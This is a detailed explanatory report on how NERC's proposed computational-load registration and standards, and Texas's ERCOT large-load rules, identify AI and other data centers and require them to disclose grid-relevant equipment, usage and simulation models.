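A threshold for individual sites also fits poorly with how load losses have happened, because many moderate losses can add up to a large one. In July 2024, about 60 load points in Northern Virginia together lost some 1,500 MW, an average of 25 MW each. Many of these sites could still have to register, since some of the points may belong to the same campus and a site's total load may be much larger than the part it lost.

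NERC plans to deal with such clusters through the companies that study the grid. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), which Eric Meier of ERCOT presented to a Texas working group, lists a proposed standard on how planners and operators should study the clustered loss and reconnection of computational loads. Planners could include unregistered sites in these studies, but they would have no direct federal right to data from those sites.

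### Hard cases

Many data centers belong to a landlord that provides the building, power and cooling, while tenants such as AI companies install and run their own servers. The landlord owns and maintains the site, so it would be the Computational Load Owner. The operator is harder to identify. If operating a site means running its electrical and cooling systems, the landlord would register as both owner and operator, and the tenant would not appear on the registry. If operating means controlling the computers, the tenant would be the operator.

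The planned duties do not settle whether the landlord or the tenant must register. Under the draft standards, a Computational Load Operator must be reachable by grid operators and train its staff to handle their spoken instructions. A landlord's control room can do that, but only the tenant may be able to reduce the computing load in an orderly way. If several tenants share a building, the 50 MW test applies to the whole site, so the landlord may have to register even if every tenant is small. A company that rents computing time from a cloud provider neither owns nor operates the site on any natural reading.

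**Two adjoining buildings of 40 MW each** are probably a single 80 MW site if one company owns both. The definition allows for several buildings, and the threshold counts all points of connection together, so separate power lines would not help the owner avoid registration. This is less clear if the buildings belong to different companies, or to two subsidiaries of the same one. The definition requires "a single location" but does not specify whether a road, a property line or a difference in ownership divides one location from another. Owners would have had less to gain from splitting a site this way under the April draft, because each building would have exceeded the draft's 20 MW threshold on its own.

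A data center campus that uses 200 MW, generates 180 MW itself and takes 20 MW from the grid would probably have to register, because the threshold refers to connected load, not net purchases. Counting the full load makes sense for reliability, because the grid may suddenly have to supply all 200 MW if the generators fail. A campus with no grid connection would fall outside the definition.

FERC has raised similar concerns about data centers that share a site with a power plant. In 2025 comments to FERC, NERC quoted FERC's statement that such arrangements could affect both reliability and the adequacy of supply. The new standards account for these arrangements by including power plant owners among the companies that may own a data center's main transformer. The owner of the generators may also fall under NERC's existing categories for power plants. Meier reports that a later standard is to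 coordinate how loads and generators at the same connection point must stay connected during disturbances.

A 60 MW data center might receive power at a distribution voltage of 34,500 volts from a utility substation connected to a 138,000-volt line. The site is exempt if the voltage test applies to the customer's own connection, but it must register if the test applies to the equipment that supplies the site, because the substation transformer meets the test.

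News reports and ERCOT's summary describe the threshold as the voltage at which the site connects, which favors the exemption. But the words "supplied through electrical equipment" are broader, and the draft standards provide for a local distribution company to own the main transformer. Under the narrow reading, a company could change its status by having the utility own the transformer, without reducing the risk the site poses to the grid. The broad reading would exclude very few sites unless NERC limited it to nearby or dedicated equipment, because almost every customer receives power that has passed through high-voltage equipment.

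A steelworks that uses 240 MW might add a 60 MW data hall. Computing would then account for 20% of the combined load, so the whole property would not "primarily" contain IT infrastructure, but the data hall might qualify as a site by itself. The definition does not specify whether to measure "primarily" by power, floor area or something else, or how to separate a building from the property around it.

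The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which operates the grid in much of the central United States, has proposed a numerical test that would avoid this difficulty. It defines a computational load as a site above 50 MW with at least 25 MW of demand from IT equipment (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*). The steelworks would clearly meet that definition. A weakness of the test is that somebody has to measure or declare the IT demand separately from the site's other demand.

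### The ballot and the filing with FERC

NERC's board approves changes to the registration criteria, which are part of the Rules of Procedure, after public comment. The standards also need a favorable industry ballot. The ballot covered three new standards: CLO-001 on studies and modeling data, CLO-002 on operational data and communications, and CLO-003 on protection and event recording. An earlier plan used the abbreviation CLE instead of CLO, after the single category in the April draft.

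Most of the language in the standards comes from existing rules for utilities and power plants. According to Meier, the drafters chose the actions that would have the most effect and that they could finish in 2026. They left out technical details that were still changing or might need to differ between regions. They also postponed until the second phase the requirement to stay connected during disturbances.

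NERC (2026) also sought comment on revised versions of FAC-001 and FAC-002, its existing standards on connecting new facilities. The revisions remove Computational Load Sites from the customer facilities those standards cover. Brinckman explains that a company might otherwise face penalties under two standards for the same failure.

The first ballot ran from September 9 to 18. A company and its affiliates could cast only one vote in each industry segment, which limited the influence of utilities with many subsidiaries. Large electricity users have their own segment, so data center companies could take part. In a separate, non-binding poll, NERC asked how serious it should rate violations of each requirement. The rating affects the size of penalties.

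The standards passed their final ballot less than four weeks later, as Patel (2026) reported on October 15 in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reported the same day that they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators, and that the thresholds remained at 50 MW and 100,000 volts. Passing required a two-thirds majority, so the standards had broad support among the companies that took part, though not necessarily among data center owners, whose segment is only one of several.

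NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, as Patel later reported. NERC's board must therefore have adopted the standards between mid-October and the filing, earlier than the December date in NERC's July plan. NERC filed about eight months after appointing a drafting team.

FERC had not announced a decision by early December 2026. Brinckman expected approval in the first quarter of 2027, and Meier advised companies in Texas to prepare for implementation to begin that year. Both wrote in August, before the final ballot, so these dates are estimates, not legal deadlines. Companies may face different starting dates for different duties because CLO-002 and CLO-003 each have their own implementation plan, while CLO-001 shares one with the two revised FAC standards.

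When NERC extended registration to smaller solar, wind and battery plants, it planned for the first group of standards to apply to them from May 15, 2026, almost two years after FERC approved the registration criteria. The wait should be shorter for data centers because NERC prepared their standards and criteria together.

The timing of the second phase is less certain. Meier lists proposals on reporting unexpected load losses and checking computer models against actual events, in addition to the duty to stay connected. NERC is replacing its Standards Committee as part of a wider reform of how it writes standards, and Meier warns this could affect when work on some of the proposals begins.

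### Whether an electricity customer is a "user" of the Bulk-Power System

NERC can register data centers only if section 215 of the Federal Power Act reaches them. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Section 215 gives FERC jurisdiction over all users, owners and operators of the Bulk-Power System for the purpose of enforcing reliability standards.
2. A data center that takes power from the Bulk-Power System is one of its users.
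3. The new requirements serve the reliable operation of that system.
4. The exclusion for local distribution does not remove the data center from federal jurisdiction.

The first premise is hard to dispute because it closely follows the statute. This jurisdiction also extends further than most of FERC's powers, since it includes city-owned utilities and the Texas grid. NERC (2026) cited its authority over "owners, operators, or users" when its board took up large loads at its April 2026 meeting.

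Most of the argument depends on the word "user", which section 215 does not define. In ordinary English, a company that draws 500 MW from a transmission line is using the transmission system. Congress also listed users separately from owners and operators, so the word should cover at least some companies that neither own nor operate any part of the grid.

"Users" could also have a narrower meaning that covers companies that buy and sell power at wholesale or arrange for its transmission, but not their retail customers, such as data centers. The Federal Power Act generally leaves retail sales to the states. This reading also fits NERC's past practice of not registering companies merely for consuming power.

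That history is weak evidence about the limits of NERC's authority, because NERC has never tried to register everyone it could. Certrec summarizes its position in the comments to FERC by saying that the standards need not cover everyone under NERC's authority, but an assessment of risk must. This also answers the objection that if drawing power makes a company a user, every household is one too. Households might fall within the statute, but the registration criteria exclude them because they pose no material risk on their own. The difficulty is that this makes the 50 MW limit NERC's policy choice, subject to FERC's approval, rather than a boundary set by Congress. NERC had proposed 20 MW only four months earlier.

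The link between data centers and reliable operation is based on the load losses. The statute is meant to prevent instability, uncontrolled separation of the grid and cascading failures. FERC wrote in its July order that computational loads had "caused or contributed to the instability" of the Bulk-Power System in multiple disturbances. An opponent could point out that this is stronger than NERC's own judgment that the rises in frequency and voltage in July 2024 did not threaten reliability. But the purpose of a standard is to prevent a collapse, and FERC does not have to wait for one before approving it. The load losses also grew from about 1,500 MW in 2024 to about 3,800 MW in 2026, which strengthens the case.

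The exclusion for local distribution matters most for sites that connect at lower voltages. It covers local distribution facilities but does not expressly cover customers who receive power through them. NERC could argue that these customers still use the larger system, but this would bring federal regulation much closer to the retail service that states oversee. The 100,000-volt threshold avoids most of this problem if NERC applies it to the site's own connection. The legal case for registration is therefore strongest for a large data center connected directly to a transmission line and weakest for one behind a local utility's substation.

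NERC published a response to comments with its August draft. The revisions narrowed the criteria by raising both thresholds, but NERC kept the principle of registering customers directly. FERC did not discuss the meaning of "user" in its July order, but it evidently assumed that section 215 covers at least some computational load entities, since it told NERC to write criteria for them.

If FERC approves the criteria, an affected company can ask it to reconsider and then challenge the decision in a federal appeals court. The Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that courts must interpret ambiguous statutes for themselves instead of deferring to the agency that administers them. The appeals court could therefore consider FERC's reading of "user" but would not have to follow it.

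## How Texas identifies large loads

Texas's rules apply when a customer asks for a connection, so the state does not have to decide whether a data center is a "user" of the Bulk-Power System. ERCOT learns of a site from the utility that receives the developer's request, while NERC plans to identify data centers by registering their owners and operators. Developers have a strong reason to cooperate because a large site cannot start drawing power without ERCOT's approval. That incentive is much weaker for sites that were already running when the rules took effect.

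### The 75 MW class

Two changes to ERCOT's rules created the Large Load class. Nodal Protocol Revision Request 1234 (NPRR1234) amended the market rules, and Planning Guide Revision Request 115 (PGRR115) amended the planning rules. The PUCT approved both on May 15, 2025. A Large Load is a single site with a peak demand of 75 MW or more, regardless of how it uses the power. NPRR1234 also set modeling standards for loads of 25 MW or more.

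ERCOT began handling requests from large loads under an interim process in March 2022. ERCOT (2023) proposed registering the customers themselves and collecting data from sites as small as 25 MW. Under the 2025 rules, developers give their information to their utility, which passes it to ERCOT.

ERCOT's Planning Guide, in the version that ERCOT (2026) published in July, lists three events that bring a site into the process:

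- a new Large Load;
- a change that raises an existing site's peak demand by 75 MW or more;
- a change that connects an existing Large Load to a different part of the network.

The second item may leave a gap. A data center that grows from 60 to 130 MW crosses the threshold but adds only 70 MW. It needs an ERCOT study only if it counts as a "new" Large Load, and the list does not define "new."

### Senate Bill 6

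Texas wrote the 75 MW threshold for large loads into state law in June 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which also gives large customers several duties. The PUCT may set a lower threshold if necessary, according to Compute Law Blog, a legal news site.

A developer must tell the utility if it is pursuing a substantially similar request elsewhere in Texas whose approval would lead it to materially change, delay or withdraw this one. This helps planners avoid counting one project several times. The utility depends on the developer's own account of its plans, and the developer may withhold or anonymize commercially sensitive details.

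Developers must also disclose on-site backup generation. According to Compute Law Blog, this covers generators that cannot export power to the grid and can together serve at least half of the site's demand. A 300 MW data center would have to disclose 150 MW of diesel generators but not 140 MW. An AI training site that backs up only its cooling and control systems might not have to disclose its generators.

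The law requires developers to pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and prove site control, meaning a legal right to use the land. The PUCT has proposed that developers also post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt of requested peak demand. These costs are small compared with the cost of a data center, but they discourage developers from filing many requests for projects they may never build.

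Large customers that connect after 2025 must be able to reduce their demand in a grid emergency. ERCOT can also direct sites with enough backup generation to run it or cut their load, which is one reason for the disclosure duty. Butler (2026), in *ERCOT Operations*, illustrated how ERCOT might curtail large loads when it expects an emergency, but as of June 2026 ERCOT had not yet decided how far ahead to look or what conditions would trigger a cut.

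A new Large Load needs the PUCT's approval to share a site with certain existing power plants and take power from them directly, an arrangement called net metering. The rule covers stand-alone generators registered with ERCOT as of September 1, 2025. The generator's owner notifies ERCOT, which studies the effect on the grid before the PUCT decides. This arrangement can leave other customers with less supply, even though the load seems to have its own power source.

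By April 2026, the PUCT had adopted section 25.205, its rule on these shared sites. Applications under the rule require a completed study of the new load. Vistra (2026), a power company, warned that this requirement could cause delays because ERCOT's proposed schedule gave utilities until May 2027 to finish one part of the study. ERCOT's final rules let utilities complete individual studies for projects with applications filed at the PUCT by March 4, 2026.

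The PUCT's general connection standards were still a proposal in April 2026, but developers already have to meet much of the proposal to enter ERCOT's new group study. ERCOT (2026) planned to use the proposed standards as the study's entry criteria, and the final criteria require disclosures, proof of site control and, in many cases, the $50,000 per megawatt.

### One 300 MW project from request to operation

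Suppose a developer planned a 300 MW data center under the individual study process that ERCOT used until July 2026. Each step would have left a record:

| Step | What happens | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer applies to the utility | Information form and load survey |
| Study | The utility studies the effect on the grid and ERCOT reviews the results | Study report, computer model of the site, schedule for increasing demand |
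| Commitment | The developer signs an agreement and provides security | Interconnection agreement, disclosures, proof of site control |
| Stability check | ERCOT studies the site together with other new loads and generators | Quarterly Stability Assessment |
| Approval to energize | ERCOT decides whether the site may draw power | Energization request and approval |
| Operation | ERCOT tracks the site's demand and includes it in grid models | Highest observed demand, entry in the models |

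ERCOT requires the load survey for every Large Load request. The version published by ERCOT (2025) asks for the type of load, chosen from a list, total consumption, a site plan and a schedule of demand growth. Utilities may ask for more. AEP Texas, for example, asks for a list of overlapping requests and evidence that the developer can pay, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

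The utility then carries out the Large Load Interconnection Study, which has three parts. A steady-state analysis checks whether the extra 300 MW would overload lines or push voltages outside their limits. A short-circuit analysis checks whether protective equipment can handle the currents a fault would produce. A stability analysis simulates the seconds after a fault to see whether the site and the surrounding grid recover.

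The study also needs a Load Commissioning Plan, which might show the data center using 100 MW in its first year, 200 MW in its second and 300 MW in its third. The plan is useful for forecasting, but the site may never use as much power as the developer intends.

The security would be $15 million at $50,000 per megawatt, the default rate under the group study's rules when the utility has no better basis for estimating the cost of grid upgrades. *ERCOT's Proposed "Batch Zero" Process* (Johnson, 2026) describes an earlier draft that would have required $60 million for this project, based on security of $100,000 per megawatt plus a non-refundable fee of the same amount.

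The site must then pass a Quarterly Stability Assessment. A project that meets the requirements by November 1 can expect to start drawing power in the second quarter of the following year. After the assessment, ERCOT must also approve a separate energization request from the developer.

ERCOT lists the site as "approved to energize but not operational" until it sees the site running. According to its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), ERCOT measures each operating site by its highest demand to date, even if sites peaked at different times. If the data center's highest demand so far is 120 MW, ERCOT would count 120 MW as operating, not 300 MW.

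### How many projects are waiting

The queue of large-load requests has grown very quickly:

| Date | Requests (GW) | Share from data centers |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 63 | |
| October 2025 | Over 200 | Over 80%, including crypto mines |
| November 2025 | 226 | About 77% |
| April 2026 | 410 | About 87% |
| June 2026 | 438 | Nearly 90% |
| August 2026 | 474 | About 90% |

A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. The October count comes from Henry's *Large Load Update*, the November figures from Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, and the April figures from Vegas's *ERCOT Update* (2026). The latest total, from the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), is more than five times ERCOT's record peak demand.

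Texas will need far less than 474 GW for these projects. Under the old process, a company could join the queue by filling out an information form, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*, and speculators did so without the money or customers for a data center. Some requests are duplicates. ERCOT had estimated that up to 228 GW could come online by 2032, but its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, called that figure too high in June 2026, according to *Texas advances major grid rules for data centers* (Webb, 2026).

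The independent tracker lli-radar's *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live* compiled ERCOT's slides and found that 9,042 MW had approval to energize in March 2026, but only 3,883 MW was operating, less than 1% of the queue. The queue is good evidence of which regions and industries interest developers, but a poor guide to how many data centers Texas will have.

### Group studies under Batch Zero

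Studying each project individually did not work with so many requests. Each utility studied its own projects, often without knowing everything other utilities were planning. A new project nearby, or a change to an existing one, could invalidate a finished study. The utility then had to repeat the work, which delayed the project and increased its cost.

ERCOT therefore decided to study many projects together, starting with a transitional group called Batch Zero. The rules are in PGRR145 and a related change to the market rules, NPRR1325. ERCOT's board adopted them on June 2, 2026, and the PUCT approved them on June 18. ERCOT (2026) says it is the first grid operator in the country to allocate capacity to large customers this way.

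ERCOT sorts projects into three categories, and the 300 MW data center's category depends on its progress by July 2026. If it was already operating, or had finished its studies and met the commitment criteria, it could qualify as "base load" and keep its full 300 MW. One way to qualify was for the developer to have ordered all equipment with a lead time of 18 months or more, told the utility to start building the connection, and secured a customer for at least five years.

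A project that had completed only some of its studies could enter as "studied load". ERCOT would compare it with the other projects and might offer it 300 MW, a smaller amount, or nothing until a later batch. A developer who had filed little more than the initial form would have to wait for a future batch. ERCOT planned to start accepting applications for the next batch in summer 2027.

In early June, ERCOT expected about 100 GW of projects to qualify for Batch Zero. By mid-August, it was preparing to check 250 to 300 projects with a total demand of about 200 GW (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). Some of these projects may fail the checks, but both figures are large for a grid whose record demand was below 100 GW.

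### The governor's audit

ERCOT was due to announce the classifications on August 7, 2026. Four days earlier, Governor Greg Abbott told the PUCT and ERCOT to audit every data center in the connection process before allowing any more to proceed. ERCOT paused the Batch Zero study and stopped approving new data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more. Other large loads, such as factories, could still receive approval. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) points out that the order did not ban data center development.

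The pause immediately affected seventeen large data centers and crypto mines, with an eventual peak demand of 6,608 MW, that needed only ERCOT's final approval to start drawing power. Chad Seely, ERCOT's general counsel, told the PUCT on August 20 that ERCOT would miss the April 9, 2027 deadline for its Batch Zero study, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026).

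ERCOT had planned to check some of the developers' claims after classifying the projects, but the governor's order put the checks first. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) lists the sworn statements that developers submitted and the documents ERCOT might request to support them, such as purchase orders, contracts and delivery schedules. ERCOT may also inspect sites that expect to start drawing power before April 2027. A project loses its place if its developer made a materially false statement or does not respond.

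These checks make the records much more reliable, because ERCOT previously relied mainly on developers' statements and utilities' confirmation. The checks could also show who will use a site, because developers of some projects must confirm that they are the electricity customer or have a binding contract with one. That customer could be an AI company, but it could also be a landlord whose tenants do not appear in the contract.

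In a separate review, ERCOT is asking data centers and crypto mines about their effects on the state and local communities. The questions cover:

- projected annual and peak electricity use, and any on-site generation;
- water use and cooling technology;
- tax breaks and other public money;
- measures to limit noise and other effects on neighbors;
- ownership and controlling interests.

The review covers sites of 25 MW or more that have not yet started drawing power. In April, ERCOT knew of 157 such data centers and crypto mines between 25 and 75 MW, totaling 8,766 MW of demand. The Batch Zero rules do not apply to sites of this size, and utilities can continue to connect them. Answers to the ownership question may fill an important gap in NERC's planned registry, which could list a project subsidiary without naming its parent. But Gibson Dunn notes that the governor's letter did not specify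 how much detail companies must give about their corporate structure.

ERCOT conditionally classified the projects while the checks continued. The law firm Baker Botts advised developers that they had only three business days to dispute a reclassification. ERCOT plans to file reports on the audit and the community review on December 10, 2026, a week before the PUCT meets to discuss them. Approvals for large data centers remain on hold until ERCOT completes the verification.

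### Voluntary registration of loads that can be curtailed

A site that can reduce its consumption on request may register with ERCOT as a Load Resource and earn money by offering this service to the market. This registration is voluntary and separate from the process that every Large Load must complete to connect.

Registrants state their site's load type on the form, and the list of types published by ERCOT (2025) includes "Data Center (Artificial Intelligence)" as its own category. This list is more specific than NERC's draft criteria, which put AI sites in the same categories as other data centers and crypto mines. But the registration data cover only sites that choose to register, and ERCOT treats the information as confidential, so the data would be a poor basis for counting the AI data centers in Texas.

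ERCOT's stakeholders have also approved a way to register loads that can be curtailed under certain grid conditions, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT TAC Approves Tabled Curtailable Load NPRR*. Under Batch Zero, a developer can also commit to becoming a Provisional Controllable Load Resource, which lets ERCOT reduce the site's consumption when nearby lines are congested. In return, the site can use some of the available grid capacity before the utility finishes building new lines.

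Our 300 MW data center might receive 200 MW of firm capacity and use the other 100 MW only when the local grid can carry it. This could suit AI training, since a company can pause a training run more easily than a service its customers are using. The arrangement is voluntary, but a developer that chooses it must sign a notarized commitment and then follow ERCOT's instructions.

### Which sites fall under only one set of rules

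A large new data center in Texas will usually have to comply with both ERCOT's rules and NERC's, if FERC approves NERC's proposal. The two differ in several ways:

| | Texas Large Load | NERC's proposed registration |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | 75 MW of peak demand | 50 MW of connected load |
| Minimum voltage | None | 100,000 volts |
| Type of site | Any | Primarily computing |
| What triggers the duty | A request to connect or expand | Owning or operating a qualifying site |
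| Main consequence for a new site | No power until ERCOT approves | Financial penalties for violating standards |

A new 60 MW data center on a 138,000-volt line would have to register with NERC but would not be a Texas Large Load. It would still have to answer ERCOT's community impact questions if it had not started drawing power. A 300 MW steelworks would be a Large Load in Texas, but NERC would not register it because its main purpose is not computing.

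A 100 MW data center that receives power at 34,500 volts from a local utility is a Large Load in Texas, but whether it must register with NERC depends on how NERC applies its voltage test.

ERCOT and NERC also treat older sites differently. A 200 MW data center that opened in 2020 never went through ERCOT's large-load process, although ERCOT includes its demand in the Batch Zero study. Under NERC's criteria, its owner and operator would have to register regardless of when it opened. The owner and operator of a similar data center in El Paso, which is outside ERCOT's grid, would also have to register.

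## What a data center must disclose about its equipment and use

Grid planners can use registrations and connection requests to find out where large data centers are and how much power their owners want. To prevent load losses like those in Virginia, planners also need technical data from owners to predict how each site will respond in the seconds after a fault. NERC and ERCOT have both drafted rules on what owners must provide. NERC's rules would also require owners to state how much computing equipment a site contains and what they expect to use it for.

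### How planners model a data center

A dynamic model is a set of equations and settings that represents a site in a simulation of the grid. At each step, the simulation calculates the voltage and frequency at the site's connection and uses the model to calculate how much power the site would draw in response.

Suppose a fault lowers the voltage at a 200 MW data center to 75% of normal for a tenth of a second. The simulated grid loses 200 MW of load if the UPS in the model switches to its batteries below 80%, but none if it switches below 70%. A planner with the wrong threshold will either recommend unnecessary upgrades or miss a real danger. The error grows when many sites share a design, because planners combine the data they receive into a model of a whole interconnection. NERC's *Reliability Standard MOD-032-1* already governs that process for power plants and transmission equipment.

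An ERCOT (2025) presentation on large loads compares three kinds of simulation that planners use. A steady-state calculation gives a snapshot of power flows and takes less than a second. A conventional dynamic simulation models the grid through a disturbance, but it usually relies on positive-sequence voltage, the simplification that obscured the depth of single-phase faults in Texas. An electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation represents each phase separately and advances in steps of 10 to 50 millionths of a second. It can capture fast electronic controls, but a run takes ten minutes to several hours.

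*ERCOT Large Load Modeling Requirements and Model Quality Test* (Kang, 2026) explains that the composite model planners use for ordinary customers does not capture data centers, and that no standard model for them exists yet. ERCOT's interim solution is to model each site in two parts. If cooling accounts for 30% of the load, planners represent that part with the composite model and the other 70%, the power electronics, with a model written for the purpose. Planners therefore have a practical reason to ask how much of a site's load is computing equipment.

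### What CLO-001 requires

CLO-001 borrows most of its language from four existing standards on connection studies and modeling data. Meier's summary of the August 2026 draft includes these requirements, though NERC may have changed some details before the final ballot in October:

- The utility or power plant owner that provides the connection must write requirements specific to computational loads. These must explain how to give notice of a new site or of a "qualified change" to an existing one.
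- Planners must study every new site and every qualified change, using steady-state, short-circuit and dynamic analysis. The site's owner must cooperate.
- Each planning coordinator must define "qualified change" and publish its definition.
- Planners must specify the modeling data they need from owners. At a minimum, the data must cover the settings that determine when the site disconnects and how it recovers, how much IT infrastructure the site contains (as an amount or a percentage), and how the owner expects to use that equipment or expects it to behave.
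- Owners must update the data at least every 13 months. They must also do so after a qualified change, and after commissioning if the finished site differs from the model.
- Owners must give the transmission planner evidence that the adjustable settings in the model match those of the installed equipment.

The additional updates do not extend the 13-month deadline for the next regular update. If an owner submits its data in January 2028 and reports a qualified change in June, the next regular update is still due by February 2029.

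The last item on the list is model verification. ERCOT has required something similar of power plants since March 2021, and its *Model Verification Requirement* (2022) describes what plant owners submit. Owners list the site-specific settings in the model beside those in the equipment, and support the comparison with screenshots of the control software or a commissioning report signed by the manufacturer. ERCOT had no standard format for this evidence.

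Verification is a weaker check than validation, in which engineers compare the model's predictions with how the site behaved in a real disturbance. A model can have every setting right and still fail to predict a load loss because it omits something, such as a control that counts voltage dips. Until NERC adopts its planned validation standard, planners will have proof of a site's settings but no federal right to have the model tested against real disturbances.

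### Changes that trigger a new study

The definition of a qualified change will determine how often a data center has to go back to its planners. Uptime Institute's *Draft grid rules position data centers as active grid participants* (2026), a commentary on a preliminary draft of the standards, says a planner could base the definition on the electrical equipment between the grid and the servers, or on the IT equipment itself, including the type of computing and the installed firmware and software.

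Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centers, prefers the first. Power-quality equipment has well-defined characteristics, so planners could set limits on changes in voltage, frequency and harmonics (distortions of the current at multiples of 60 hertz). Uptime argues that new IT equipment will rarely change how a site behaves electrically, and that the equipment between the servers and the grid can compensate when it does.

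AI training may be an important exception. ESIG's *Large Data Center Load Study Considerations* (2025) lists the same interface hardware for training as for inference (running finished AI models for users), but gives variable power demand as the key feature of training. A site could therefore switch from inference to training without replacing anything between its servers and the grid, and its demand could start to swing. Planners would catch this under Uptime's approach only if their limits covered swings in demand and somebody measured them.

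NERC's Level 3 alert named conversion from crypto mining to AI training as a change that should trigger a study. CLO-001 lets each planning coordinator decide which changes require one, so the same conversion could require a study in one region but not in another.

Texas has its own proposed trigger for the data centers and crypto mines that ERCOT calls Large Computational Loads. ERCOT would review a change at an existing site if it materially alters the site's "dynamic characteristics or operating behavior" in a way that may affect ride-through. "Operating behavior" could include a change in workload, but a switch to training that made demand more variable without affecting how the site rides through a fault would not clearly qualify.

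### The amount of computing equipment and its expected use

The two items on IT infrastructure are the closest CLO-001 comes to covering AI. Neither has an obvious counterpart in the rules for power plants.

The first disclosure does not specify what an owner should measure. "Amount" could mean megawatts or a number of servers, and "percentage" could refer to the site's power or to its equipment. Megawatts would be the most useful unit for a planner who has to split the load into cooling and electronics. An owner would then report, for example, that 160 MW of a 200 MW site is IT load. That figure would describe computing far better than total demand at the site boundary, but it would be an expected or maximum value, not a record of use.

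According to Uptime Institute, the preliminary draft asked for the quantity or percentage "by infrastructure type" without defining the types. Uptime proposed five:

- standard computing and cloud services;
- standard computing combined with AI inference on specialized chips (ASICs, designed for a narrow range of tasks);
- inference on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI companies use;
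- high-performance computing, such as scientific simulation;
- AI training.

Meier's summary of the August draft doesn't mention these categories or any others. Planners may create their own categories when they write their data requirements, but they have little reason to do so before FERC approves the standard. The AI data center category on ERCOT's Load Resource form covers both training and inference, which Uptime would separate.

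Uptime's list also combines types of hardware with what the hardware is used for. A planner can check whether a building contains GPUs, but a company can use the same GPUs for training one week and inference the next. An answer about use would therefore describe the owner's plans, and the next regular update might be more than a year away.

The second item requires owners to disclose expected "use(s) or behavior(s)", so they can apparently choose which to disclose unless the planner's own requirements remove that choice. One owner might write "AI training", while another might write that demand can fall by 60 MW within a second and return just as fast, without naming the activity that causes it. The description of behavior is more useful in a simulation. It would also let a company meet a reliability requirement without disclosing that it trains AI models.

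Planners still have good reasons to ask about a data center's use, especially before it opens, when nobody can measure its behavior. ERCOT hired the engineering firm Electranix to study how rapid swings in demand affect power plants' generators. Electranix's *Investigation into Vulnerability of Synchronous Machines* (2025) names AI training as a source of these swings, and ERCOT planned to use the findings to develop requirements for large loads.

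### ERCOT's model tests

Texas began collecting models before NERC drafted CLO-001. ERCOT's *Large Load Stability Studies Whitepaper* (2025) requires a developer to provide a dynamic model, a completed survey and "any other information" the utility needs before a stability study can begin. ERCOT also planned a formal request in June 2025 to large data centers and crypto mines that were already running or had approval to start. ERCOT (2025) told them to complete the same survey and update their models if necessary.

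Utilities enforce these requirements by withholding the study. CenterPoint Energy's *Load Interconnection Data Request Form* requires loads of 75 MW or more to submit the survey, a conventional dynamic model, and a model for PSCAD, a program for EMT simulation. The study period does not begin until the utility has received and validated the data.

A proposed rule, Planning Guide Revision Request 144 (PGRR144), would require PSCAD models for all Large Loads and add standard tests. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2026) states that the Technical Advisory Committee, which represents market participants, recommended the rule on August 26, 2026. It would take effect on the first of the month after the PUCT approves it. NERC has moved more slowly on EMT models. Mali (2026) reports in *Reliability Compliance Update* that NERC's Standards Committee discontinued a project on them in August, intending to reconsider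 it under a new process.

PGRR144 contains four tests:

| Test | What it simulates | Which sites |
|---|---|---|
| Flat start | A grid with no disturbance | All Large Loads |
| Large voltage disturbance | Low and high voltage at the site's connection | All Large Loads |
| Converter voltage test | Low and high voltage at one type of power converter | Data centers and crypto mines |
| Converter subsynchronous test | A sweep of frequencies, mainly below 60 hertz | Data centers and crypto mines |

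The flat start test checks that the model begins in a stable condition. If the simulated power drifts when nothing has happened, the results of a simulated fault will be unreliable. For power plants, ERCOT's *Dynamics Working Group Procedure Manual* (2026) specifies a run of at least 20 seconds, during which voltage, power and frequency should stay nearly constant.

In the large voltage disturbance test, the engineer changes the voltage at the site's connection and records how much power the model draws. Kang's 25-second example includes a gradual change in voltage, a shallow fault, a deep fault and a period of high voltage. A data center's model has to meet the Texas ride-through requirements. For a steelworks or other industrial site, ERCOT would use the result only to understand how the site responds.

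The other two tests compare a model with real hardware. Power converters, such as the rectifier in a UPS, largely determine how a data center responds to a voltage dip. Engineers can connect a converter's actual controls to a real-time simulation of the rest of the grid, apply a disturbance, and compare the response with a PSCAD simulation of the same disturbance. The subsynchronous test checks for frequencies at which the converter could interact badly with turbine shafts or transmission equipment.

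Manufacturers generally run these tests in their own laboratories, once for each model or family of converters, so a developer that buys a common product may be able to use an existing report. But the tests validate a component, and how a finished site behaves also depends on its protection settings, cooling and control schemes. Kang cautions that completing the site-level tests does not mean ERCOT has found that a data center will comply with the ride-through rule in operation.

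ERCOT and the utility would review each model before the stability study and again before the Quarterly Stability Assessment. Data centers and crypto mines would face a third review before they first draw power. For that review, the developer would have to submit a model of the site as built, identify any differences from the version ERCOT studied, and attest that the data match the settings in the field. ERCOT would have ten business days to respond and could take up to twenty more.

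### A specimen disclosure for a 200 MW training site

A hypothetical AI training site in Texas connects at 138,000 volts. Its computing equipment uses 160 MW, and its cooling and other systems use 40 MW. The table assumes that CLO-001 takes effect as drafted in August and that the PUCT approves PGRR144.

| Item | Specimen answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Response to low voltage | Disconnects after 0.3 seconds below 50% of normal voltage; resumes full load within 1 second of recovery | Required by NERC and ERCOT |
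| Computing equipment | 160 MW, or 80% of the load | Required by NERC |
| Expected use or behavior | AI training; demand can swing by 60 MW within a second | Required by NERC; the planner decides how much detail |
| Simulation models | Conventional dynamic model and PSCAD model of the whole site | Required by ERCOT; NERC lets planners specify the data |
| Site-level tests | Results and simulation files for the flat start and voltage tests | Required by ERCOT |
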